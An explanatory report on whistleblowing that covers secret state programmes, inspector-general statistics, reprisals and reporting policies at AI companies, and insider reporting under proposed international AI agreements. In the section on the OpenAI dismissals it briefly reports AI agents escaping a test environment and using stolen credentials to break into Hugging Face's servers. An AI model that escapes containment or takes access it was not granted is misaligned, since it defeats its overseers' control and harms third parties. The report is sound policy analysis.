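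The experiment probably exaggerates how much protection encourages false reports. Without protection, employers dismissed nearly all unproductive employees, so a false report was often the only way to keep the job, and it carried no penalty. Most real employees aren't about to lose their jobs, and the law generally protects only those who reasonably believe what they report. OSHA's dismissal of 56 per cent of cases doesn't show that whistleblowers lie, because a case can fail for lack of proof, and these cases were about retaliation rather than the wrongdoing originally reported.

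The evidence on rewards is more reassuring. Dey and colleagues found that when rewards were larger, the share of lawsuits that the government joined rose by 3.2 per cent and the share that settled rose by 3 per cent. Both shares should have fallen if larger rewards mainly attracted baseless lawsuits. Government investigations also became 36.5 per cent longer, which Dey and colleagues take as a sign that the new information was worth pursuing.

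The rise in settlements is weaker evidence than it seems, because the court rulings gave whistleblowers more power to negotiate them. Longer investigations could also mean that the cases were less clear. The increase in cases that the government joined is better evidence, since its lawyers have little reason to spend years on a claim they think is false. Only about 30 per cent of all the lawsuits settled, and many of the rest may have been weak.

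False reports are a bigger problem when the wrongdoing is rare and each report takes a lot of work to check. Suppose a verifier oversees 1,000 laboratories, of which 10 are cheating. If people report 9 of the 10 and also falsely report 2 per cent of the honest laboratories, the verifier receives 9 true reports and about 20 false ones. About two-thirds of the reports are wrong, but checking 29 laboratories is still far less work than checking 1,000.

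## Secret government programmes and the absence of a lawful channel

The protections described so far depend on a witness having somebody she may lawfully tell. In a secret government programme she may have nobody, or only officials who already know about the wrongdoing and approve of it. The closest available figures come from the inspectors general of the American armed forces and intelligence agencies, who uphold very few complaints of reprisal. The other evidence is mainly the histories of a few people who became famous.

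### What secrecy changes

Suppose a chemist at a military laboratory purifies a compound and sends it to another building. Her managers divide up access to information, so she doesn't know what the other building does with the compound, and asking would break the rules. If it is misused there, she won't know there is anything to report. Most of the more than 100,000 people who worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also did not know what they were making.

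If the chemist does work out that the compound is for a banned weapon, telling an outsider is a crime. Her employer can also withdraw her security clearance, the official permission to see secret material. She would then lose her job and be ineligible for most similar ones, which also require a clearance. She can't freely ask a lawyer or a colleague for advice, since explaining the problem could be illegal too. She may therefore never find out whether the work is illegal, whether she has a lawful way to report it, or whether someone has already reported it.

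Most of this should discourage reporting, but dividing up access could also encourage it. In the bystander experiments, people were more willing to speak up when they thought few others knew. The chemist has good reason to think few others know, though that also makes her easier to trace.

Officials do use security clearances to punish people. DoD OIG's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation* (2024) upheld a complaint that a Navy official in a case from a cyberwarfare unit at Fort Meade, Maryland, had recommended revoking someone's access to classified information as a reprisal. Such cases are hard to prove because a clearance depends on a judgement about trustworthiness, and a manager can easily present a report of wrongdoing as a sign of unreliability. The inspector general did not uphold another complaint about lost access. The Black Vault reports that staff who handled the clearance in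 that case had privately questioned what the complainant had done that counted as whistleblowing.

### No channel, a paper channel and a controlled one

The chemist has no channel if the law forbids her to tell anybody outside the programme. She has a channel on paper if a statute lets her write to an inspector who can't protect her or rarely investigates. She has a controlled channel if the inspector is competent but needs permission to open a case from the minister who ordered the programme.

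A reporting channel controlled by the people running a secret programme can be more dangerous for a witness than no channel, because a complaint reveals the objector to those people. A witness who suspects this has reason to stay silent, leave, or go straight to an outsider, whereas ordinary whistleblowers nearly always report internally first.

### The American route for classified complaints

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 excludes American intelligence staff. They have had their own procedure since the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), written for Congress, traces the history of the 1998 act.

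An employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law, to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress. If the inspector general rejects the complaint, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first notify the head of the agency and follow the head's instructions for protecting secrets. An agency head who has a conflict of interest is supposed to pass the complaint to somebody else, but it is the agency head who decides whether there is a conflict.

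Until 2010 this channel existed largely on paper, because the 1998 Act explained how to complain but did not forbid reprisals. Congress added a general ban in 2010. In 2012 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), which specifically banned retaliating against intelligence employees through personnel decisions or by revoking their clearances. It also let them request a review by their agency's inspector general and then by a panel of three inspectors general. Congress wrote these protections into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors in 2018. That was five years after Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked classified documents to the press and claimed that official channels did not protect contractors.

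The procedure still has large gaps:

| Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The head of an agency must consider a finding of reprisal but may reject the remedy | The employer has the last word |
| Courts can't review how an agency handled a complaint | An employee can't sue if the procedure fails |
| The Director of National Intelligence can stop an inquiry by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests | The director must explain this to Congress within seven days, but the inquiry stops |
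| Disagreements about public policy are not urgent concerns | Officials may describe an authorised programme as a policy choice |
| Disclosures to the media or a foreign government have no protection | An employee who goes outside can face prosecution |

These protections would also not cover someone who took classified evidence to an international inspector, unless Congress changed the law, either on its own or because of an AI agreement.

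In August 2019 an intelligence employee used the procedure to file a complaint alleging that President Donald Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent within the 14 days allowed. The acting Director of National Intelligence then consulted the White House, whose lawyers replied that executive privilege covered much of the complaint. Justice Department lawyers said it was not an urgent concern, partly because the president is not a member of the intelligence community.

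The acting director therefore missed the seven-day deadline. Atkinson told the House intelligence committee that the director was withholding a complaint, and the director sent it to the committee on 25 September, about a month after receiving it from Atkinson. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. The channel eventually worked, but only because Atkinson could tell Congress that the complaint existed. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

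In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what is urgent, which settles one of the two disputes in that case but not what happens when a president claims privilege. Another law broadened the definition of an urgent concern, which no longer has to involve classified information. ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?*, the official guide for intelligence staff, still cites PPD-19 as one basis for their protection.

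An inspector general's independence also depends on job security, and the mass dismissals of January 2025 showed how easily a president can remove inspectors general. More recently, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began a sweeping investigation of leaks. Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman, called it part of an "effort to create fear" and said that Congress had received no information about it (CBS News' *Rep. Jason Crow says Congress hasn't been briefed on Hegseth leak investigation* (2026)).

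Some officials still use the lawful routes. Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026) is a letter to two senators on behalf of a former supervisory intelligence analyst at the FBI, which has its own whistleblower rules. Fields alleges that senior officials ordered investigations of people for protesting against immigration enforcement. She says she went to Congress only after she raised this internally and suffered reprisals that forced her out.

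### How often inspectors general uphold complaints

A reprisal complaint can fail because the inspector general never investigates it or because the investigation finds no reprisal. Published figures often cover only one of these stages, so they seem to conflict more than they do.

Several of the figures come from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, and from Smithberger, who testified to Congress for the group. The most recent come from DoD OIG (2026), the Defense Department's inspector general. The most striking come from a review of six intelligence agencies by staff of the intelligence community's inspector general. That office never published the review, but journalists obtained its findings, and Techdirt's *Inspector General For Intelligence Community Buried Report Showing Whistleblower Retaliation* repeats the main figures.

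| Cases | Result |
|---|---|
| Military complaints, financial year 2011 (POGO) | Under 10% upheld |
| Military complaints since 2011 (Smithberger) | 86% dismissed without a full investigation |
| Defense civilian and contractor complaints, 2013–2015 (POGO) | 91% dismissed without investigation |
| Alleged reprisals in six intelligence agencies, 2010s (Techdirt) | 1 of 190 decided for the whistleblower |
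| Defense reprisal investigations, April–September 2025 (DoD OIG) | 1 of 9 upheld |

The 91 per cent figure is less damning than it looks because many of those dismissals were referrals. The Defense Department's inspector general usually tells civilian employees to take their complaints to the Office of Special Counsel.

The last two rows may also be closer than they seem. If an inspector general investigates 9 per cent of complaints and upholds 11 per cent of those it investigates, about 1 complaint in 100 succeeds. This is only a rough guide, because it combines figures from different years and groups of people, but it shows how 11 per cent of investigations can succeed even when almost no complaints do.

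One success in 190 is hard to explain by weak complaints, even allowing for cases that were still open. The unpublished review concluded, in a passage that The Daily Beast quotes, that investigations which ignored the legal standards left "minimal chance for a complainant to have a reprisal complaint substantiated". It also found that panels of outside inspectors general almost never heard appeals. The one successful case took 742 days, and a complaint from 2010 still had no ruling.

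Some complainants get a remedy without having their complaint upheld. In the 2021 financial year, the Defense Department's inspector general closed 23 investigations and settled 29 complaints through mediation or similar means, according to Whistleblower Network News. A count of upheld cases leaves out these settlements.

Having a complaint upheld doesn't guarantee a remedy either. In August and September 2025, the Defense Department's inspector general received updates on four cases it had upheld. Three were still awaiting a decision or the end of a lawsuit. The Army closed the fourth without acting against the person responsible.

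Officers who try to stop subordinates from contacting Congress or an inspector general may be easier to catch than those who retaliate. The same office upheld two of the four such complaints of restriction it investigated in that half-year. In one, a Navy captain had told a lieutenant commander in a letter that he could "not communicate" with "other entities" about certain matters. The letter proved the case, whereas in a reprisal case the investigator has to establish a motive.

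Figures for the following six months are less detailed. DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) reported a combined 15 investigations of reprisal, restriction and misconduct by senior officials, compared with 16 in the previous half-year. DIA OIG, the Defense Intelligence Agency's own watchdog, did not uphold reprisal allegations in four cases in one half-year, but found abuse of authority and prohibited personnel practices in another.

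### Delay and confidentiality

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has repeatedly found that these investigations are slow. In a 2017 review, it found that the Defense Department's inspector general had missed its deadlines in more than 83 per cent of civilian and contractor investigations over three years. The goal for most civilian employees' cases was 240 days, but the average in 2015 was 608. GAO found that about 85 per cent of the inspector general's investigations of reprisal and senior officials' misconduct still ran late in 2018.

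The intelligence agencies are not clearly faster. In 2020, GAO examined six of their inspectors general. Over two years, these offices had received 5,794 complaints of all kinds, not just reprisal, and opened 960 investigations. Investigations took an average of 113 to 410 days to close, depending on the office, and the 87 still open had lasted an average of 589 days. A long wait is especially hard on someone whose clearance is in dispute, because she may have no useful work until the case ends.

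Confidentiality was also weaker than a witness might expect. GAO found that between 2016 and 2018, employees in the inspector general offices of the Defense Department and the armed services could see sensitive whistleblower records that they had no need to see. Some could see complainants' names. This is alarming for anyone reporting a secret that only a dozen people know.

These figures suggest that a witness who expects little help from the official channel is being realistic, though they don't measure how many witnesses in secret work stay silent.

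### Four people who objected

**Joseph Rotblat** joined the Manhattan Project in 1944 as a physicist on the British team because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In a 1985 essay he recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he no longer thought the work was justified and asked to leave.

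Joseph Rotblat explained his reasons for leaving the Manhattan Project to James Chadwick, the head of the British team, but did not try to stop the project. Two governments had approved it, and no outside body could lawfully hear an objection. Security officers confronted him with a file accusing him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He showed that parts of it were false, and they let him go on condition that he kept his reasons from his colleagues, who heard that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland. Nobody prosecuted him, and he later shared the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons.

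**Mordechai Vanunu**, the Dimona technician, photographed the plant before he lost his job there in 1985. He went to a British newspaper the next year and is not known to have complained internally first. He thought Israelis had a right to know their government had built nuclear weapons, and he hoped publicity would start a debate. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Rome before the article appeared. He spent about 11 years of his 18-year sentence in solitary confinement, and after his release the authorities restricted his travel and his contact with foreigners. Israel kept its weapons and still neither confirms nor denies having them.

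**Vil Mirzayanov** was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed the nerve agents now known as Novichok. He ran the department that prevented foreign spies from detecting the institute's work, which gave him an unusually wide view of the programme. He objected that Moscow was developing new chemical weapons while negotiating a treaty to ban them, and he hoped that exposing the new agents would bring them under the ban.

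He published a first article in a Moscow newspaper in 1991, and the institute dismissed him. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, published a fuller account in *Moscow News*. The security service arrested him the next month for revealing state secrets. His trial began behind closed doors in 1994, but prosecutors dropped the case that March after protests in Russia and abroad. The treaty's members added Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals only in 2019, after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury.

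**Thomas Drake**, a senior executive at the NSA, believed that the agency was wasting over a billion dollars on a surveillance system and spying on Americans illegally. He expected the official channels to work. From 2001 he reported his concerns to his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and congressional investigators. He also helped the Defense Department's inspector general with an inquiry that four other people had requested. The inquiry largely supported their criticism of the surveillance system, but the public saw only a heavily censored version of its report.

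Drake then contacted a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*. In 2007 the FBI searched the homes of the four people who had requested the inquiry, and later Drake's, while looking for the source of a different newspaper's story about warrantless wiretapping. Prosecutors charged him in 2010 with ten felonies that carried up to 35 years in prison. The case collapsed, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received a year's probation. By then he had lost his career and was working in an Apple shop. John Crane, a former senior official in the Defense Department inspector general's office, later alleged that his colleagues had given Drake's name to the Justice Department, which would mean that using the official channel helped prosecutors find him.

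### Which predictors held

All four men thought the wrong was grave, as the research on seriousness predicts. Job duty explains less, because none of them was employed to expose his programme, although Drake, like every federal employee, had a general duty to disclose waste and abuse. But Drake's and Mirzayanov's jobs did let them see across the divisions that kept most of their colleagues ignorant.

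Drake probably believed, at least at first, that reporting the wrong would correct it. Vanunu is less likely to have believed this, because he could hardly have expected Israel to give up its weapons. Someone who believes that the public has a right to know may consider a disclosure worthwhile even if the programme continues.

Of the four, only Drake showed the usual preference for internal channels, and he was also the only one with an official procedure designed for complaints like his. Vanunu and Mirzayanov made their most damaging disclosures after losing their jobs, when an employer had less to take from them. A verifier might therefore do well to be easy for former staff to reach.

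The punishments fit the threat account of retaliation better than the power account. Drake's seniority did not protect him once he had embarrassed the agency, while Rotblat, who exposed nothing when he left, was punished fairly lightly.

### Why famous cases can't give a rate

These comparisons are weak evidence because all four men are known for having objected. To learn whether serious wrongs prompt people to act, a researcher would need to compare these men with colleagues who thought the same wrong was just as serious but kept quiet, and hardly any of those colleagues left a record. Rotblat recalled that some scientists at Los Alamos had qualms but feared for their careers, though he could report only the reasons people were willing to give him.

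Even people who act on moral objections can be missing from the historical record. Rotblat is often called the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. But his colleagues heard that he left because of his wife, and historians might have believed this if he had never corrected it. Others may have left on moral grounds without ever saying so.

Programmes that nobody discovered are missing too. Suppose historians know of ten secret programmes, each with 1,000 informed staff, and four of them were each exposed by one insider. That suggests insiders expose 40 per cent of programmes. If another 30 programmes of the same size stayed hidden, the true share is 10 per cent, and the share of informed staff who exposed anything falls from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Historians can't tell which figures are right, because they don't know how many programmes stayed hidden.

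The record probably also exaggerates how badly such people fare, since a kidnapping or a trial attracts far more attention than a quiet resignation. And if an inspector general ever persuaded an agency to stop an illegal secret programme, the complaint that led to the intervention may still be classified.

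## Reporting channels and reprisals at AI companies

An engineer at a large AI company is better placed to report wrongdoing than someone in a secret state programme, because she can lawfully take evidence of a crime to a regulator. Her position is weaker if she thinks a model is dangerous but nobody has broken a law, or if she wants to tell a journalist or an outside researcher. She may also have millions of dollars in company shares to lose. There are almost no figures on how often AI staff report problems, so the evidence is mostly company policies and individual cases.

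### What the companies have published

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. Anthropic still had no public policy in November 2025, according to *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's safety ratings of AI companies. Anthropic published one soon afterwards, but it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, notes that Anthropic has separate, unpublished policies for lawbreaking and other misconduct. AIWI also reports that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not yet published their whistleblowing policies when OpenAI revised its own.

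Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for breaches of the scaling policy. The anonymous channel runs on software from NAVEX, the hotline company whose records Stubben and Welch studied. A channel for breaches of a company's own rules covers less if the company relaxes those rules.

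In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies to describe their policies. Four answered in detail, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined.

| What the policy includes, by the company's own account | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible dangers that may break no specific policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misleading the public or regulators about AI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
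| Technical protection for anonymous reporters | Yes | Yes | Yes | None specified |
| Set penalties for people who retaliate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All four companies said that their investigators could open a case involving senior managers, and hire outside experts, without asking for approval. If so, these channels are more independent than the intelligence agencies' procedure, in which the head of the agency makes the final decision. But outsiders can't check the answers about unpublished policies. Google DeepMind said its policy was public and pointed to Google's general code of conduct, which AIWI evidently did not count as a published policy.

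OpenAI's answers are easier to check, and one seems to overstate its protections. The survey asked whether the policy protects disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "full" protection, but the passage it quoted in support mentions only government agencies.

When AIWI's *AI Companies* rated six developers on transparency, none published figures on how many reports it received or what happened to the people who made them. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a good policy works.

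### Two procedures at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns". Misconduct includes lawbreaking and intentional breaches of the company's safety policies. A safety concern is any good-faith belief that a product could harm customers, third parties or society, so it can cover something legal.

The company also handles misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. Staff can report misconduct to a manager, the legal department, human resources or several other recipients. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people. Staff can take a safety concern to the compliance team, openly or through an anonymous line. The team consults experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders or a committee of the board. This process has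 no deadline. Its purpose is to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and under the policy it is not a formal investigation.

Suppose a researcher thinks that OpenAI is about to release a model that could help people make a biological weapon, and the compliance team finds that the executives responsible have read her analysis and decided to go ahead. The team has then done what the procedure requires, even if she is right about the danger. A company could hardly let every worried employee stop a release, but someone in her position may well expect a report to change nothing.

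OpenAI's staff may also go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company first, and the policy forbids retaliation for doing so in good faith. Unauthorised disclosure to anyone else, including the press, counts as misconduct. According to an appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect going public in limited circumstances, such as imminent danger, so a researcher in Paris might be protected for a disclosure that could lead to dismissal in San Francisco.

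### Shares, contracts and leak tracing

AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. If a researcher has been promised $4 million in shares over four years and loses her job after one, she forfeits $3 million. Her employer can impose this loss by dismissing her, without suing her or mentioning her report. The unemployment benefits that encouraged other American workers to complain would replace almost none of the lost shares' value.

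Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. According to AIWI, he risked about $2 million, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth, which would have left them with roughly $350,000. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, that is equivalent to halving one's wealth nearly three times.

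The arrangement became public in May 2024 and OpenAI later dropped it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts that in July insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators, and that OpenAI denied this. OpenAI now tells the Future of Life Institute that it uses non-disparagement clauses only where both sides agree not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses still limit some public statements about safety, and so do Google DeepMind's. Anthropic said its agreements contain no clauses that could deter such disclosures.

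In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as Right to Warn. They argued that insiders were "among the few people who can hold" AI companies "accountable to the public". They wanted staff to have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI's current policy protects reports to regulators and provides an anonymous reporting line, but it names no independent expert body that staff may approach on their own initiative.

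An employee who leaks to a newspaper anonymously may still be identified. In February 2026, according to AIWI's summary of press reports, OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT with access to workplace messages, email and documents. It compared leaked news stories with internal material to find out who had seen the information. If a newspaper quoted two documents, one open to 300 employees and the other to 200, and only 15 people could open both, the company could narrow its search to those 15. A company has good reasons to trace leaks of trade secrets, but the same tool would also find someone who leaked evidence of a danger.

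The industry is also small, so a researcher who falls out with one frontier company has few others to go to, and managers at these companies may know each other. But the companies compete hard for the same people. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and researchers who openly attack their employers' strategy. Staff say they helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, several colleagues endorsed his concerns and stayed in their jobs.

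This fits the power account of retaliation, at least for the stars. But Curi mostly describes dissent, in which people give opinions about matters that are already public. Companies may be much less tolerant of staff who pass on information.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate.

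Around 1 October OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and later alleged a pattern of misconduct. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but did not describe what the three had done.

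The three denied wrongdoing in a joint letter on 8 October, and each gave a different account of the reason. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He said that communicating with METR was his job. Wang said the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Koch (2026), who founded AIWI, adds in an opinion piece, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that Wang said she had opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

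Later in the month, reports emerged that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety research group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). This is weak evidence for either side, because people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks. Once the messages are gone, neither the company nor the researchers can prove whether they contained secrets.

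On 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked him to say by 13 November what the three had shared and with whom, whether the company had fired anybody else for raising safety concerns, and whether it would promise not to fire people who share safety information. Their letter cites a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

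If Korbak's account is right, he lost his job over something close to role-prescribed reporting, while if OpenAI's is right, the three broke rules that any company handling dangerous technology needs. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and the three cases may have different explanations. Either way, the dismissals could frighten other staff, because employees who don't know which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal can't tell which conversations are safe and may avoid them altogether.

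### What is known about AI staff who speak up

AIWI's 2026 collection of cases covers six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous disclosures. The six are Kokotajlo, Frances Haugen (Facebook), Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru (Google), Lukasz Krupski (Tesla) and Shane Jones (Microsoft). AIWI found that all six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and that the company changed something in every case. Three later founded organisations. Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

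Like the famous cases from secret programmes, AIWI's 22 cases can't give a success rate. AIWI picked them from more than 70, used only public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. Several of the named cases also have little to do with advanced AI. Poulson, for example, objected to a censored search engine for China. AIWI is also inconsistent about impact. It credits Kokotajlo's case with influencing several pieces of legislation, but elsewhere in the same article calls the direct link to policy unknown.

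All 16 anonymous cases reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosure is now far outpacing disclosure by named people. That may be true, since there were 16 anonymous cases in one year and six named cases over several years, but it depends on what AIWI counted. One of the 16 is a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of AI, in which the engineers are recorded only as expressing concern internally.

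There is less evidence about staff who stay silent. AIWI's interviews with current and former employees and contractors suggest that many don't know about or understand their company's reporting system. Some suspect that reporting would be useless or even a trap. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on how to report. These accounts match research on fear and futility in other workplaces, but AIWI gives no sample size, so we can't tell from them how common such worries are.

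AIWI has also been recruiting for a larger survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and has promised a report. The survey covers which concerns staff could raise and what stops them from doing so. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and because they volunteer, they may not be typical of AI staff.

### When the danger is legal

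Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report lawbreaking, but an AI company can often build something its own staff consider catastrophic without breaking any law. The newer rules deal with this problem in different ways.

| Law | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | The state attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company |
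| New York's RAISE Act | It has no whistleblower clause; general state labour law covers some public dangers | Under the labour law, a supervisor or public body |
| EU whistleblower directive and AI Act | Mostly no, but the AI Act makes more dangers illegal | The company, public authorities and sometimes the press |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Yes, for some dangers to health, safety or national security | Regulators, Congress, certain people in the company |

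SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects a report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 can't be sure that a court would call the risk material.

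This protection also applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who discovers such a risk by chance would have to rely on California's general law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking. Transformer notes that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly. Neither METR nor Redwood Research is a public authority, so SB 53 would probably not protect an employee for telling them about a danger, however grave.

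European whistleblower law generally protects reports of illegal conduct, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that ignores such a risk may therefore be breaking the law in Europe, though not in most of the United States. In late 2025, the EU opened a secure online channel for reports about AI.

The American bill, introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025, would protect employees who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that protections framed around public health might cover some catastrophic risks but less clearly cover stranger ones, such as AI systems that are dangerously good at persuasion. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied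 against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, openly support SB 53.

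## Whether insiders would expose a covert AI programme

The government that should hear complaints about a covert AI programme might be running it, so several proposals for international AI agreements would let staff report to a foreign or international inspector instead. How well this would work depends on numbers that nobody has measured. On one set of assumptions, a programme with 300 staff has an 84 per cent chance of producing at least one report, and on another the chance is about 16 per cent.

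### Why AI agreements would rely on insiders

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Any such delay agreement needs a way to catch states that cheat. Most proposals focus on AI chips, because only a few companies can make them and training a leading model takes thousands of them.

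In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task into preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, tracking new chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip), but smaller sites look like ordinary buildings. Five of the eight proposals they examined include protection for whistleblowers.

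A secret AI programme could have access to many chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Research is even easier to conceal than large-scale training. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power for about half of the innovations behind two well-known models. He lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned research. In his judgement, which is not based on tests, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects.

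### What the proposals offer

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the reporting channel in most detail. Encrypted messages don't protect an employee if a camera is watching her screen or the state has tampered with her computer, so the paper proposes that the inspected state send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the verifier has secured. All visits would last the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something.

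During the visit, an employee could read what her employer had declared about her work and say whether it was true. In a low-tech version, she would use a computer that representatives of both sides supervise without seeing the screen. The two sides would agree beforehand on what the verifier may ask, and employees could tell their employer if the verifier pressed them for trade secrets. Baker and colleagues also suggest training, financial rewards and asylum.

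The obvious weakness is that a state is unlikely to send the staff of a secret laboratory to meet inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier check the list of employees against publication records and social media. They add that any impostors on the list could reveal the deception. Tracking where leading researchers work would also help. If forty of a country's best AI researchers have taken vaguely described jobs at one ministry, the verifier can ask to meet them.

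Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and setting up reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance. They think such a whistleblower programme could be ready in under a year, whereas many of the technical methods they discuss need years of research.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest legal text, a draft treaty that would ban the largest training runs and require any cluster of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, to be in a monitored facility. Employees, contractors, officials and suppliers could report violations, and the protections would cover them, their families and their close associates. Non-disclosure agreements that forbid such reports would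 be void. Member states would offer asylum, travel documents and a safe way out. Scher and colleagues mention payments as an option but left them out of the draft because some governments might see them as bribing citizens to betray their country.

The draft treaty would require its technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities, but also to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. The second requirement could badly undermine the rest of the draft, because an engineer in an American or Chinese programme would want to know which rule takes priority before she told the body anything that could identify her.

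### The argument in six premises

The case for relying on insiders can be set out like this:

1. Some insiders know enough to recognise the breach.
2. Some of those people think it is grave.
3. Some of those feel responsible for reporting it.
4. Some of those expect a report to work.
5. Some of those accept the risk.
6. There are enough insiders for at least one person to pass all five tests.

Federal employees named lack of proof more often than any other concern about reporting, and secrecy makes proof harder to get. Baker and colleagues list many people who would have information about an undeclared data centre, including builders, security guards, chip suppliers and lawyers. But an electrician who wires the building may assume the government has declared it. The verifier could solve this by letting anyone ask whether a site is on the register. A simple limit such as 16 chips also helps,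 because a technician can count chips without knowing what they are for.

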